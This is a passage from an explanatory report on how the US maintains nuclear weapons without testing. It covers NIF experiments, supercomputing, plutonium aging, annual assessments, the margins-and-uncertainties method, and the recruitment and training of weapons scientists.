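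The record dates from April 7, 2025, when 2.08 MJ of laser energy produced 8.6 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes this as a retest of an improved design that had earlier produced 5 MJ, and credits the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery. A Russian report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), explains a change in the capsule, whose carbon shell contains some tungsten to protect the fuel from heating too early. In the old design, the tungsten sat in a layer with sharp edges. Simulations showed that these edges could make the implosion unstable and mix shell material into the fuel. Livermore therefore made the amount of tungsten rise and fall gradually, and two experiments with the new design produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old one. In this case, the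 simulations had found a real weakness that scientists could confirm by experiment.

The two newest NIF yields are lower, but neither experiment aimed for a record. In June 2025 a team led by Los Alamos produced 2.4 MJ using a hohlraum with windows. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025) presents this as a new tool for stewardship, because X-rays from the burning fuel can pass through the windows to samples outside. On October 1, 2025, Livermore bombarded samples of weapons-grade plutonium with neutrons from a 3.6 MJ shot to help judge whether a warhead would survive a nearby nuclear explosion.

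Even the record shot released only about as much energy as two kilograms of TNT. After 1976, the United States limited its nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about 70 million times as much. A two-millimeter capsule can produce some of the conditions inside a secondary, but scientists still need simulations to apply the results to a warhead.

NIF is also wearing out. Livermore has lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ as a precaution while it refurbishes the equipment around the target chamber. The lab wants to add more laser glass, which would raise the maximum to 2.6 MJ and make yields above 30 MJ possible. Brunton (2026), NIF's director, expects the upgraded laser to begin operating in 2032 if the upgrade is funded.

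The NNSA found it awkward to say how badly stewardship needed ignition. In 2010 it worried that the auditors' criticism of NIF would make people think existing methods of certifying warheads were inadequate. Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010) quotes the auditors' reply that the NNSA's own documents had said these methods might become inadequate without NIF. By 2016 the government had certified the stockpile every year for two decades without a single ignition shot, so ignition had not been necessary for certification, although it may matter more as the weapons age.

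### Making computers fast enough

The laboratories used simulation to connect these partial experiments. Scientists divided the operation of a weapon into steps, modeled each step, checked the models against experiments, and combined the models in large programs that simulate the whole explosion.

The planners had given themselves ten years to build computers that could do this. They estimated the machines would have to be 10,000 times as fast as the best available in 1993.

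A 10,000-fold increase in computer speed over ten years takes a little more than 13 doublings, or one about every nine months. Under the usual reading of Moore's law, the computer industry's rule of thumb, speed doubled every 18 months, which would have produced only about a 100-fold gain in that time. If the laboratories had waited for the industry, their computers would have been about 100 times too slow. The gap was even larger for the machines they used for everyday weapons calculations, which would have to become a million times faster, doubling every six months.

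They needed so much speed partly because a real implosion has three dimensions. Nuckolls had made his estimate in the 1960s with a one-dimensional model, which treats the capsule as a perfect sphere and so can't show it collapsing unevenly. A program that tracks 1,000 points along a line needs a billion to cover a cube in the same detail.

The Energy Department created the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to close the gap. ASCI relied on massively parallel processing, in which thousands of processors work on different parts of a problem at the same time. This was risky because the technology was only just becoming available. The laboratories worked with computer companies on the machines and on new software that could divide up the calculations. The laboratories also took turns buying computers, so that each new one was larger than the last.

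The first machine to reach one teraflop, or a trillion calculations per second, came in 1996, and the first to reach the goal of 100 teraflops came in 2005. That was twelve years after the planners made their estimate, although Reis and colleagues say the program met its milestones. If 100 teraflops was a 10,000-fold improvement, the starting point was about a hundredth of a teraflop. By this rough calculation, the first 100-fold gain took three years and the second took nine, close to the ordinary pace of Moore's law. The move to parallel machines seems to have given the laboratories one large jump at the beginning rather than a permanently faster rate of progress. By 2016 they had reached about 200 times the original goal.

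Faster computers solved only part of the problem, because the models they ran could still be wrong. The Energy Department therefore set a stricter standard, which it calls predictive capability. Scientists have to predict an experiment's result and state their uncertainty in advance, and the actual result has to fall within that range. They can use NIF and DARHT to test the programs this way for parts of a weapon, but not for the complete explosion, so the laboratories also needed a way to decide how much uncertainty a weapon could tolerate. They call this quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

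### How long does plutonium last?

The laboratories used nearly all of these tools to study how plutonium ages. Plutonium is radioactive, so a pit slowly changes even if nobody touches it. As its atoms decay, they give off helium nuclei and damage the structure of the surrounding metal. When stewardship began, people had been making plutonium metal for barely fifty years, so no older samples existed. If the old pits were about to fail, the country would have to build replacements almost from scratch, because Rocky Flats had closed.

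Many experts feared void swelling, in which the helium would collect in bubbles that merged into larger holes, making the metal weaker and less dense quite suddenly. A pit might look sound for decades, then deteriorate within a few years. Designers would have wanted to know well before this started, because even a small difference in density can affect an implosion.

To study the question, the scientists examined the structure of old plutonium from the stockpile. They modeled radiation damage atom by atom, and separately modeled how the grains of the metal would respond. They also added plutonium-238 to some samples to make them age faster. It decays more than 250 times as fast as the plutonium-239 that makes up most of a pit, so these samples could build up in a few years the kind of damage that would take many decades in an ordinary pit.

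They found that the bubbles became more numerous with age but did not merge. Each bubble seemed to stop growing once the pressure of the helium inside matched the strength of the surrounding metal. Other properties changed smoothly, without the sudden decline that people had feared. In October 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore reported that most pits in most weapon types should last at least 85 years. A pit made in 1980 would be good until at least 2065. The government could therefore plan to refurbish warheads for another 20 to 30 years of service while keeping their original pits.

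This was probably the best early evidence that stewardship could answer a question about the stockpile that had no obvious answer in 1992. A nuclear test would have been a poor way to answer it, because a successful test of a 30-year-old pit would have shown only that one pit still worked at 30. The laboratories would have learned very little about how pits would perform at 60.

The estimate still depended on assumptions. An accelerated sample might not age exactly like a real pit, because the damage accumulates over years instead of decades and the metal has less time to repair itself. Most of the measurements also came from plutonium that was not under implosion conditions. Reis and colleagues wrote in 2016 that scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives crush it, and would need subcritical experiments with better instruments to get it.

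Since then Livermore has learned to make one of the missing measurements, the temperature of plutonium at pressures of hundreds of gigapascals, or millions of times atmospheric pressure. This temperature is an input to the equations that describe how a pit responds to an implosion, and earlier experiments at such pressures had not provided it. The October 2025 experiment at NIF also tested how gram-sized samples of old and new plutonium withstood neutrons. The old samples came from an existing W87-0 pit and the new ones from a W87-1 pit that Los Alamos had recently made. The experiment did not test how the plutonium had aged, so it could not replace an implosion experiment with aged plutonium.

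### Experiments that could prove the designers wrong

The planners had a second reason for choosing such difficult projects. According to Reis and colleagues, designing, building and running the new machines would show that the laboratories were still competent, which would help deter other countries. The Energy Department added that the projects would challenge the laboratories' expertise. A program that only inspected old warheads would have given young scientists few chances to make bold predictions and find out when they were wrong.

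Livermore's scientists predicted that the National Ignition Facility (NIF) would achieve ignition, publicly missed their deadline, spent a decade finding out why, and then succeeded. This experience was much closer to that of the test-era designers than anything simulation alone could provide. The National Academies had expected NIF to help attract and train people with weapons-related skills even if it never reached ignition. Herrmann, a physicist who led Livermore's weapons physics and design program, told Congress that NIF, Z and Omega provided workforce training as well as data.

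Scientists could publish much of the work from these experiments, which was another advantage over nuclear tests. The laboratories could never have opened a warhead design to outside criticism, but university physicists could check and criticize the published work and repeat some of it. Reis and colleagues think this helped the public trust the people responsible for the stockpile.

A physicist who can predict the yield of a NIF fusion capsule has shown skill with programs and physics that resemble those used for weapons, but no NIF shot can show whether the same physicist would notice that a replacement part in a 40-year-old warhead is dangerously different from the original. NIF's history also shows that hard experiments do not make an institution candid about its own work. Livermore could not dispute the yield of a shot, but for years its managers were too optimistic about costs and dates.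 In 2010 the auditors objected that Livermore's director had appointed the outside committee that reviewed the ignition campaign, and recommended that the committee report to the NNSA instead.

Livermore has recently begun to automate some of the work from which its designers learned. In one demonstration, a system built around a language model took a hand-drawn sketch of a capsule and a written request, prepared the input for a simulation, and ran thousands of variations to produce a new target design. Designers can now explore many more ideas, but new designers may do less of the work through which older ones learned which results to distrust.

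## How do the laboratories judge a weapon they cannot test?

Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia tell the President whether the warheads in their care still work and whether any needs a nuclear explosive test. They base this annual assessment on inspections of real weapons and on the experiments and simulations that replaced testing.

President Clinton made General Shalikashvili's idea of questioning the directors every year a formal requirement in August 1995, when he announced his support for a complete test ban. He added the condition that if the secretaries of energy and defense told a president that a test had become critical to confidence in a weapon, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. The Senate rejected the treaty, but the assessment continued, and Congress made it law in 2002. The current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Annual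 Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*.

### From a dismantled warhead to the President

A 2007 GAO letter to Congress describes the process, which starts with surveillance. Officials pick weapons at random from the active stockpile, and technicians take them apart, inspect them and test the parts in laboratories. The military also flies mock weapons in realistic conditions. According to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025), at least one weapon of each type goes through the Pantex Plant in Texas for each year's assessment. Sandia has also built a machine called the superfuge, which accelerates, spins, shakes and shocks hardware all at once, because parts react differently when these stresses act together.

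If the inspectors find a problem that might matter, laboratory staff open a "significant finding investigation." They try to find out what caused the problem, how much of the stockpile has it, and whether it affects safety or performance.

Los Alamos or Livermore, whichever is responsible for the nuclear part of a weapon, then writes a technical report on that weapon type with Sandia. The staff assess whether the weapon still meets the standards it met when the laboratories first certified it, but they do not certify it again. They also estimate its reliability, which the Energy Department defines as the probability that it will reach its specified yield at the target after the conditions it may go through on the way. The report goes through three to five drafts, and the other laboratories, the military and the NNSA comment on them. The NNSA tells the laboratories not to use these reports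 to argue for particular upgrades or new facilities, which they probably have an incentive to do because they depend on its budget.

Each director must also appoint a "red team", including experts from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the technical reports. Members can question employees without telling management first, and some are retired, which makes them more independent. When GAO reviewed the process, the red teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments, so they relied on asking good questions of the people who had done the work.

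The directors then write their own reports. They must say whether a nuclear test is necessary, and if so, which test and why nothing else would resolve the problem. They must also list any tests that would be useful but not necessary, which lets a director express doubt without recommending a test.

The head of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, makes a separate assessment. A panel of experts advises the commander after a conference, usually in June, that lasts about a week and includes all the organizations involved.

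The directors and the commander must finish their reports by December 1. The two secretaries pass them unaltered to the President by February 1, and the President sends them to Congress by March 15. If the President misses that deadline, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees themselves by March 30. These rules make it hard for anyone in government to soften or suppress a director's opinion. The whole process took about 14 months when GAO studied it, so each cycle began before the last one ended.

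This process is too slow for an emergency. Officials told GAO that if a weapon suddenly needed a test, they would notify the President and Congress directly. They would first consider replacing parts, refurbishing the weapon, retiring some of the stockpile, or accepting that the weapon no longer met one of its military requirements.

The participants sometimes disagree in writing. According to the summary of the 2005 assessment, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore differed over whether their scientific tools were adequate, and the laboratory directors and the commander differed over the long-term need for testing. GAO did not say who took which side.

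The letters have also changed as the testing era has receded. Mason (2021), writing as director of Los Alamos in *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, says that the letters of the mid-1990s drew heavily on the staff's recent experience of testing. Several were unclassified and only a few pages long. By the mid-2000s the directors were explaining the technical content and the tools behind their conclusions, presumably because readers could no longer rely on the directors' experience with tests.

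The annual assessment does not bind a president. In October 2025, a nominee named Beck told Senator Rosen that the assessment was the process for deciding whether there was a technical reason to test, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Later that month, Trump announced his order to test.

### Margins and uncertainties

Before the 2000s, the laboratories relied mainly on designers' judgment of how uncertain a weapon's performance was. According to the National Academies, they began using quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, in 2001. GAO reported that by 2006 the NNSA had endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing the stockpile.

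A nuclear explosion is a series of steps, and each has to go well enough to start the next. For example, the primary has to release enough energy to set off the secondary. The threshold is the lowest performance that will start the next step, and the margin, M, is how far the expected performance exceeds it. The uncertainty, U, is the uncertainty in the expected performance plus the uncertainty in the threshold, because either could be worse than the laboratories think. They want M/U to be well above 1.

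Suppose, in invented units, that designers expect a primary to yield 100 and believe the secondary needs 80. The margin, M, is 20. If the primary could yield 5 less than they expect and the secondary could need 3 more, the uncertainty, U, is 8 and M/U is 2.5. If both errors went the wrong way, the primary would still deliver 95 and the secondary would need 83.

Some years later, aging has reduced the expected yield to 92. The designers are also less sure of their numbers, and now think the yield could be 8 lower than they expect and the threshold 4 higher. M is therefore 12, U is 12, and M/U is 1.0. In the worst case the primary would deliver 84, exactly what the secondary would need. The weapon would probably still work, but its designers would have no room left for an error they hadn't thought of.

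They can improve the ratio by raising M or by lowering U:

| Situation | Expected yield | Threshold | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weapon | 100 | 80 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| After aging | 92 | 80 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Aged part replaced | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Aged part kept, but better understood | 92 | 80 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |

A new part restores the yield, but U stays a little higher than it was originally because nobody has ever exploded a weapon containing the remade part. The laboratory could instead leave the weapon alone and study the aged material to predict more precisely how the part will behave. But the experiments could cut U to 6 and also show that the expected yield was only 88, making M 8 and M/U about 1.3. The laboratory would then understand the weapon much better but still have reason to worry about it.

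With QMU, designers can track how M/U falls as the gas in a weapon's gas bottle ages and decide when to replace the bottle. Los Alamos applied the method to the W88, a Navy missile warhead with a small margin because its designers had wanted a high yield for its weight. The analysis led to two design changes that the laboratory expected to increase the margin.

### Where the uncertainty estimates come from

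Estimating U is much harder than dividing M by it. Congress asked the National Research Council to examine the method, and the council's committee reported in 2008. Its report was formally published in 2009 as *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology*. The committee called QMU "sound and valuable" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. But the chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology* also describes serious weaknesses in the estimates of uncertainty.

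The laboratories mostly estimated uncertainty by running a simulation many times with slightly different inputs and measuring how much the results varied. This works for uncertainty in inputs such as the measured properties of a metal, but not for physics that the programmers left out or represented only crudely, because that error is present in every run. The committee noted that people using this method often assumed, without saying so, that an imperfect program could still correctly calculate how sensitive a weapon was to its inputs.

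Analysts used judgment even in choosing the inputs. In the work presented to the committee, they chose a range for each input and treated every value in it as equally likely. Varying more inputs would almost certainly have widened the spread of results.

To estimate the errors in the physics itself, the laboratories compared their simulations with measurements, often from old nuclear tests. But the programs contained four adjustable numbers, or "knobs," that stood in for processes scientists did not understand in detail. Users set the knobs to values that seemed reasonable and best fit a chosen set of data. Because the knobs were fitted to those tests, agreement with them is only weak evidence about a weapon that has since aged or changed. The committee considered the knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of the nuclear explosive process.

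The committee also saw no clear way to calculate how closely a new problem resembled the old tests, or whether the error would be similar, so the laboratories had to place "heavy reliance upon expert judgment."

They had not even agreed on what U meant. Some analysts might use one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) and others two. In the first example above, where M is 20 and U is 8, both groups would report a ratio of 2.5. But if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the weapon falls short is about 1 in 160 when U is one standard deviation and about 1 in 3.5 million when U is two.

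A single ratio can also hide what kind of uncertainty the laboratory has. The committee imagined a weapon type that varies so much in manufacturing that only 90 percent of the weapons work. A commander who used two of them against a target would have a 99 percent chance that at least one worked. It then imagined a type whose weapons are nearly identical, so that scientists are 90 percent confident that they all work and think there is a 10 percent chance that they all fail. Using two of those would leave the chance of success at 90 percent.

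*QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reported that in 2007 the laboratories were still applying QMU to only one measure for each warhead, whether the primary would yield enough to drive the secondary. They had not applied it to safety or security. A representative of Sandia described that laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized."

The simulations have improved since then. Miller (2025), the former Livermore director who helped plan stewardship, reports in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the laboratories have replaced some adjustable numbers with physics models based on data. Designers once had to recalibrate for individual tests, but a single simulation approach can now match the old tests of whole categories of warhead. Miller concedes that no single approach yet matches all the tests. Most of the evidence for the program's successes is classified, so outsiders cannot judge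 how much smaller the problem has become.

QMU makes designers write down how uncertain they are, which gives their colleagues something specific to challenge, but the laboratories still need the designers just as much. The committee warned that fewer people would be able to make these judgments unless the laboratories kept giving designers serious projects and experiments.

### Experts who judge themselves

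The laboratory directors who vouch for the weapons also run the program that is supposed to make testing unnecessary. A director who asked for a test would be admitting that the program had failed, at least for that weapon. In thirty years, no director has found that a test was necessary. Since nobody explodes the weapons, that record could mean either that the weapons are sound or that the laboratories cannot see what is wrong with them.

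Mark Schneider, a former Defense Department official, made this argument bluntly in a 2025 paper calling for a return to testing. Miller, who wrote a paper in reply, quotes him as saying that certification has become "a quasi-political exercise" and that "vested interests have developed at the labs."

Miller answers that tests never provided the kind of proof Schneider wants. The laboratories never tested any weapon often enough to calculate its reliability from the results. Certification was always an expert judgment, and the present assessments are also "not a proof." Some of his colleagues speak less carefully. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence*, for example, staff member Smale says of the laboratory's old test data that "the proof is in all that history."

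Miller is right about the statistics, but tests sometimes proved the designers wrong. He gives an example from 1974, when he joined a group designing the secondary for the B77 bomb. The first design did not perform as expected, and his team designed, built and tested a replacement in about four months. In 1996 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that nearly half the weapon types introduced since 1970 had needed nuclear tests after their development, to check for a problem or fix one. Miller thinks that most of these problems belonged to the early years of the modern stockpile and are extremely unlikely to appear now. He may well be right about those faults, but his argument is less reassuring about faults that come with age or with remade parts.

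The rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos provides some protection, because the two laboratories have different programs, methods and habits of thought, and each has the skill to find the other's mistakes. In the 1990s the Energy Department planned to have each reassess the other's weapons, starting with Livermore's review of the W76, a Los Alamos warhead. Current law allows the NNSA to set up similar "dual validation teams," which must have access to all the test data and do their own calculations and experiments. These teams are more powerful than red teams, but the law requires only the red teams.

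The rival laboratories are unlikely to catch an error that they share. They rely on the same test data and have the same gaps in their understanding of the explosion. Both also depend on stewardship for their budgets, so although they compete over who understands a weapon better, neither gains much by showing that the whole approach has failed.

Experiments can prove the laboratories wrong in a way that rivals cannot. Designers had known since the 1960s that simulations of nuclear tests seemed to violate the conservation of energy. The problem became more urgent after 1992, and the laboratories eventually solved it with better theory, simulations and experiments. This is good evidence that they can find and correct deep errors in their own models. But they cannot run an experiment on the complete explosion, and when a smaller experiment gives a surprising result, the same experts still have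 to decide whether it matters for the weapon and how much to increase U.

Outside reviewers with security clearances can question those decisions. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, studied QMU at the NNSA's request in 2004 and wrote a classified appendix. Strategic Command's panel reviews the stockpile every year and can record its disagreements with the laboratories in its report to the commander.

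The National Research Council's committee thought outsiders could usefully review the laboratories' approach but could not analyze the results themselves, because most of the necessary expertise was inside the weapons laboratories. Strategic Command's panel addresses this by recruiting mainly retired laboratory employees, retired military staff and people from defense contractors. These members know enough to recognize a weak argument, and the retired scientists no longer need the program's money, but many members spent their careers learning the assumptions they are supposed to question.

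The public can check very little of this. Congress now requires the reports it receives to be submitted only in classified form, so when Sandia's director told the laboratory's newspaper in 2025 that she was "absolutely confident in the stockpile," people without clearances could not see the margins behind her statement. Miller himself wants Congress or the administration to require an extensive review by outsiders with access to all the classified data. He notes that the last such review was in 1999.

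He considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories, because the people judging the weapons may not know what they don't know. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would solve this, since they would probably succeed and might make the problem worse. A large program of difficult new designs, with some tests allowed to fail, would make designers humbler, but he thinks it would be unnecessary and too expensive.

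Each year, fewer designers have worked through a program like that. Someone who was 30 at the last test is 64 today.

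## How were new weapons scientists trained and kept?

Universities do not teach people to design nuclear weapons, largely because the science is highly classified. Before 1992 the laboratories usually hired physicists who had finished a doctorate and trained them on the job. Recruits had to be American citizens, and they had to wait for a security clearance before they could do real weapons work. They then began the apprenticeship that designers described to MacKenzie and Spinardi. It led to a test in Nevada for those whose proposals survived review.

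In the late 1990s, Congress set up the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise to examine how the laboratories could recruit and keep skilled staff without testing. Its final report (1999) called the nuclear test "the ultimate measure of competence" for designers. After testing ended in 1992, the laboratories could still hire physicists and assign them mentors, but they needed other ways to give the physicists practice and judge what they had learned.

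### Courses, mentors and universities

In October 1996 Los Alamos opened the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS) to pass on knowledge to new designers and teach them to use the archived test data. *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025) describes a three-year program, often called a graduate degree in nuclear weapons, with 10 to 15 students. Weapons design had always been a small profession. In 1998 Sandia started its own two-year course, with 12 people, to give new employees a general understanding of the weapons program.

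These courses do not seem to have shortened the apprenticeship much. In a 2016 training document, Los Alamos National Laboratory still estimated that producing a new "weaponeer" took about five to ten years, and named shortening that time as a goal. Designers had given MacKenzie and Spinardi the same range two decades earlier. Los Alamos has since begun moving some of its weapons teaching online, including a pilot for TITANS, because new employees were used to learning that way. This probably works well for physics that a teacher can write down, but a recorded lecture seems less likely to teach someone when to distrust a simulation.

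The commission expected most training to continue on the job. It suggested that new designers check the other laboratory's warheads, explain old nuclear tests that had unexpected results, explore new design ideas, and plan non-nuclear experiments. Old tests are useful for teaching because a teacher can ask a student to predict the result before revealing it. However, earlier designers had adjusted their computer programs to fit many of those results, so a student may get the right answer because of the program rather than their own judgment.

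The commission proposed replacing the nuclear test with panels of senior designers who had tested weapons themselves. The panels would draw on both laboratories and on retirees, and members would have no direct part in the work they reviewed. But the panels depended on people already near retirement, since most designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65 when the commission studied them. The survivors are now in their late seventies or older.

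The commission also wanted the laboratories to pair recruits with retired designers who could teach them, partly because the remaining senior staff would struggle to train many new people while doing their own jobs. Some employees complained that returning retirees too often did the work themselves, leaving nothing for others to learn from.

The weapons program also pays universities to do unclassified research in neighboring fields. NNSA's *2025 Academic Programs Annual* (2025) lists centers at the Colorado School of Mines for metals under extreme conditions, at Georgia Tech for the chemistry of elements heavier than uranium, and at Texas A&M for nuclear training. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Predictive science for nuclear deterrent is focus of college-based program* (2026) describes the Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program, in which laboratory scientists advise university teams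 that develop simulations. Students learn skills that the weapons laboratories need, and the laboratories get to know them before deciding whether to hire them.

Refurbishing old warheads through life extension programs gave recruits more direct practice, but how much they learned depended on their job. Engineers could still check much of their work as they always had, but they no longer gained experience designing a complete new system. Because parts wear out at different rates, technicians might need a particular skill only once in many years, so the commission wanted them trained for several jobs. The physicists who design the nuclear explosive probably gained least, since the laboratories planned to keep the original pits in most refurbished weapons.

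Life extension could still teach recruits how earlier designers had thought. An engineer replacing a material that nobody makes anymore needs to know why those designers chose it, and the commission recommended asking retired engineers while they were still available.

### The Chiles Commission

The commission is usually called the Chiles Commission, after its chairman, Henry Chiles, a retired admiral. Its eight members included the physicists Sidney Drell and Henry Kendall, as well as a former head of nuclear design at Livermore and an assistant to Livermore's director. They visited all eight sites in the weapons complex, held about 75 discussion groups with more than 1,000 employees, and sent a questionnaire to 10,700 people. A little over half replied. Unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply, but the commission's strongest evidence came from hiring and age records.

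The eight sites had cut their workforce by about 23 percent since 1993, offering older workers early retirement and hiring very few people. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions while more than 400 left. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which makes weapon components, hired 60 people while over 1,200 left.

The cuts therefore removed experienced people and kept new people from joining. More than 34 percent of the weapons workforce was over 50, compared with slightly more than 20 percent of scientists and engineers nationally. More than 60 percent of nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65.

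The laboratories had little time to act, because a recruit needed at least five years beside senior designers before working independently. Clearances were also slow, and a few years later they were taking one to two years. Someone hired in 1999 who waited a year for clearance would have finished training in about 2005. By then, every mentor who was 54 or older in 1999 would have reached 60, the average retirement age in the complex. The commission said the program was not in crisis, but warned of a "crisis of talent" within 15 years if hiring did not speed up.

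The laboratories also had trouble attracting people. In the late 1990s unemployment among American computer scientists and several kinds of engineer was between 0.9 and 1.4 percent, and the average salary offered to new computer science graduates rose by 12 percent in a single year. Students on many campuses had never heard of the weapons laboratories, which had not recruited there for years, and those who had heard of them did not expect to design anything. Foreign students, who could not do classified work, made up a third or more of graduate enrollment in several relevant subjects.

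Federal rules made it harder to recruit and keep scientists. The Energy Department controlled salaries and benefits through an appendix to each laboratory's contract, so managers could not simply match a rival offer. Recruits waiting for clearances often spent long periods on unclassified work unrelated to the job they had accepted.

The employees worried more about whether their work would continue than about any of this. They doubted the government's long-term commitment to nuclear weapons, feared that it would close more sites, and expected further layoffs. Job security, challenging work, and benefits mattered most to them. The commission thought these worries were giving weapons work the image of a "sunset industry."

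This explains why many of the commission's 12 unanimous recommendations were not about training. The commission wanted presidents and members of Congress to say repeatedly that the work would last, and it wanted a detailed plan for extending the weapons' lives so that managers could show people what they would be doing in ten years. It asked Congress to find a way to commit money for several years at a time. It also wanted the Energy Department to simplify its management, let contractors set competitive pay, and speed up clearances.

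The commission's most unusual recommendation was a reserve modeled on the military's. People with rare skills who had left the program would keep their clearances and return for a week or two of paid work each year. They would do real work beside current staff, because the commission did not think people could keep a skill by attending briefings. The reserve would cover only jobs that took years to learn. It would let the country expand the weapons program quickly, or return to testing, without waiting for a new generation to train.

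### What later reviewers found

The first follow-up came in February 2001, when the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001), chaired by the former Livermore director John Foster, told the Senate that it had found "deep morale and personnel problems" and growing deficiencies in the production plants.

Four years later Congress's auditors were much more positive. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), the weapons program had answered the Chiles Commission with a point-by-point action plan, and the eight sites had since hired 69 percent more workers with critical skills than they had lost. Sandia was offering about 1,200 internships a year and usually gave permanent jobs to about 15 percent of the interns, some 180 people. Livermore had started a fellowship in 1998 that drew 300 to 400 applicants a year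 for three to five places. Only six of its first 15 fellows became permanent employees, but the laboratory also hired about 40 people from among the applicants.

Recruiters told GAO that their best argument for joining was the work itself. This included advanced research outside weapons, which the laboratories funded partly with money their directors controlled. GAO concluded that the contractors' efforts were "generally effective."

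That verdict covered the 10,186 workers GAO counted as having critical skills, most of them engineers, scientists and technicians. GAO said it took two or three years of training to join this group. Nuclear designers were a small part of it and needed much longer. GAO based its verdict on hiring figures, the quality of each site's planning, and interviews with 20 program managers, nearly all of whom thought their own sites were in good shape. It did not test whether a designer hired in 2000 could judge an aging warhead as well as one hired in 1975.

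Several years of hiring had at best kept pace with the aging of the workforce. In 2003, about 37 percent of critically skilled workers were older than 51, compared with the commission's figure of 34 percent over 50. The comparison is rough because the two groups were not identical.

The Energy Department was putting the contract to run Los Alamos out to bid, and GAO also noted that experienced staff might retire early if a new operator offered worse pensions. The government required bidders to offer current employees the same level of pension benefits. Experts close to retirement can leave at any time, so a change that looks administrative may deprive a laboratory of several years of their teaching.

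In 2008 Chiles led another review, this time for the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. His task force looked beyond the laboratories to the military and the officials who directed nuclear policy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it criticized the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff, Strategic Command, the Air Force and Congress. One of its 23 major recommendations was an exchange program among the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NNSA, intended to keep the remaining talent in the nuclear field.

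According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), contractors at the laboratories and plants generally met their staffing plans from fiscal 2018 through 2022. Their employees left at about the same rate as government workers and much less often than workers in private industry, although departures rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans were quitting their jobs. Contractors still struggled to offer competitive pay, and told GAO that waiting for federal approvals could put them at a disadvantage in recruiting. The Chiles Commission had made nearly the same complaint 25 years earlier.

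### Designing weapons for practice

Even a well-staffed laboratory may have designers who have never designed a weapon. Since the end of the Cold War, the military had asked the Energy Department to keep the ability to design new warheads but had not ordered any. The commission recommended that engineers practice on the most similar work available. It praised a program with the Navy that would let them practice almost all of the process of designing a warhead and fitting its parts together.

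The Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress first funded in late 2004, was a more ambitious attempt. The laboratories were to design, without a nuclear test, a warhead with larger margins than the Cold War ones, so that small errors in manufacture or changes with age would matter less. Los Alamos and Livermore led competing teams, each with help from Sandia. Supporters said the competition would let young designers work on a complete warhead while people with test experience could still advise them.

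In March 2007 the government chose Livermore's design, mainly because it was closer to devices that the country had already tested. The competition taught designers that, without new tests, it would be harder to convince anyone that a less familiar design would work, even if it might be better in other ways. A good designer therefore needs to know the archive very well, and has less reason to be original than a designer of the 1960s had.

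The JASON scientists reviewed Livermore's plan later that year and judged that the laboratory needed more experiments and analysis before it could be sure of certifying the warhead. Congress then refused to fund the program for fiscal 2008. Members wanted the administration to explain its nuclear strategy before building a new warhead, and the research on plutonium aging had made replacement look less urgent. The Obama administration ended the program in 2009. Both teams had gained experience in designing a warhead and competing with each other, but neither took a warhead through production, where they would have learned which features of their designs a factory could make.

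The competition had tied training to a decision about whether the country wanted a new weapon, so the training stopped when Congress decided against the weapon. To avoid this, a National Academies committee recommended in 2015 that the laboratories compete to design, build and test prototypes without any nuclear explosion, on the clear understanding that the prototypes would never enter the stockpile.

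Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016. The laboratories were to practice every step from the first concept of a weapon to its production and deployment, and give the next generation of weapons scientists direct experience of those steps. They could build prototypes, run flight tests, and work out how to certify a design without a nuclear test. Congress also wanted them to find ways to shorten the process.

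The program can continue whether or not the military wants a new warhead, so it provides steadier practice than the canceled competition. It is also less realistic, because nobody has to depend on the result. Little of its work is public, so it is hard to say how much its designers have learned. Scheber and Harvey found that, over two decades, reviewers had repeatedly described the country's readiness to design and produce new warheads as deficient. Designers now have real projects again, including the W87-1 for land-based missiles and the W93 for submarines, so today's recruits need exercises less than those hired in 2000 did.

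### More work and fewer overseers

The insecurity that the Chiles Commission described has largely given way to NNSA's heaviest workload since the Cold War, including a $200 billion effort over two decades to modernize weapons and the buildings where people make them. Brandon Williams, who runs the agency, told Salem (2026, *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’*) that stewardship science had been essential but had come "at the expense of production." He wants to make production central again.

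NNSA has fewer federal employees to manage this. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published on October 15, 2026, reports that the agency had 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 and lost 236, or 11.9 percent, by the second quarter of fiscal 2026. That left 1,755, according to Defense Daily.

NNSA promised in 2024 to rebuild its federal workforce, and had begun to do so. In early 2025, in response to presidential directives, it stopped its workforce planning and hired very few people for about a year. WBHM's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* reports that officials were also ordered to fire hundreds of employees within hours, then paused the firings. GAO found that most departing employees chose to retire or resign, though some may have done so because of the upheaval.

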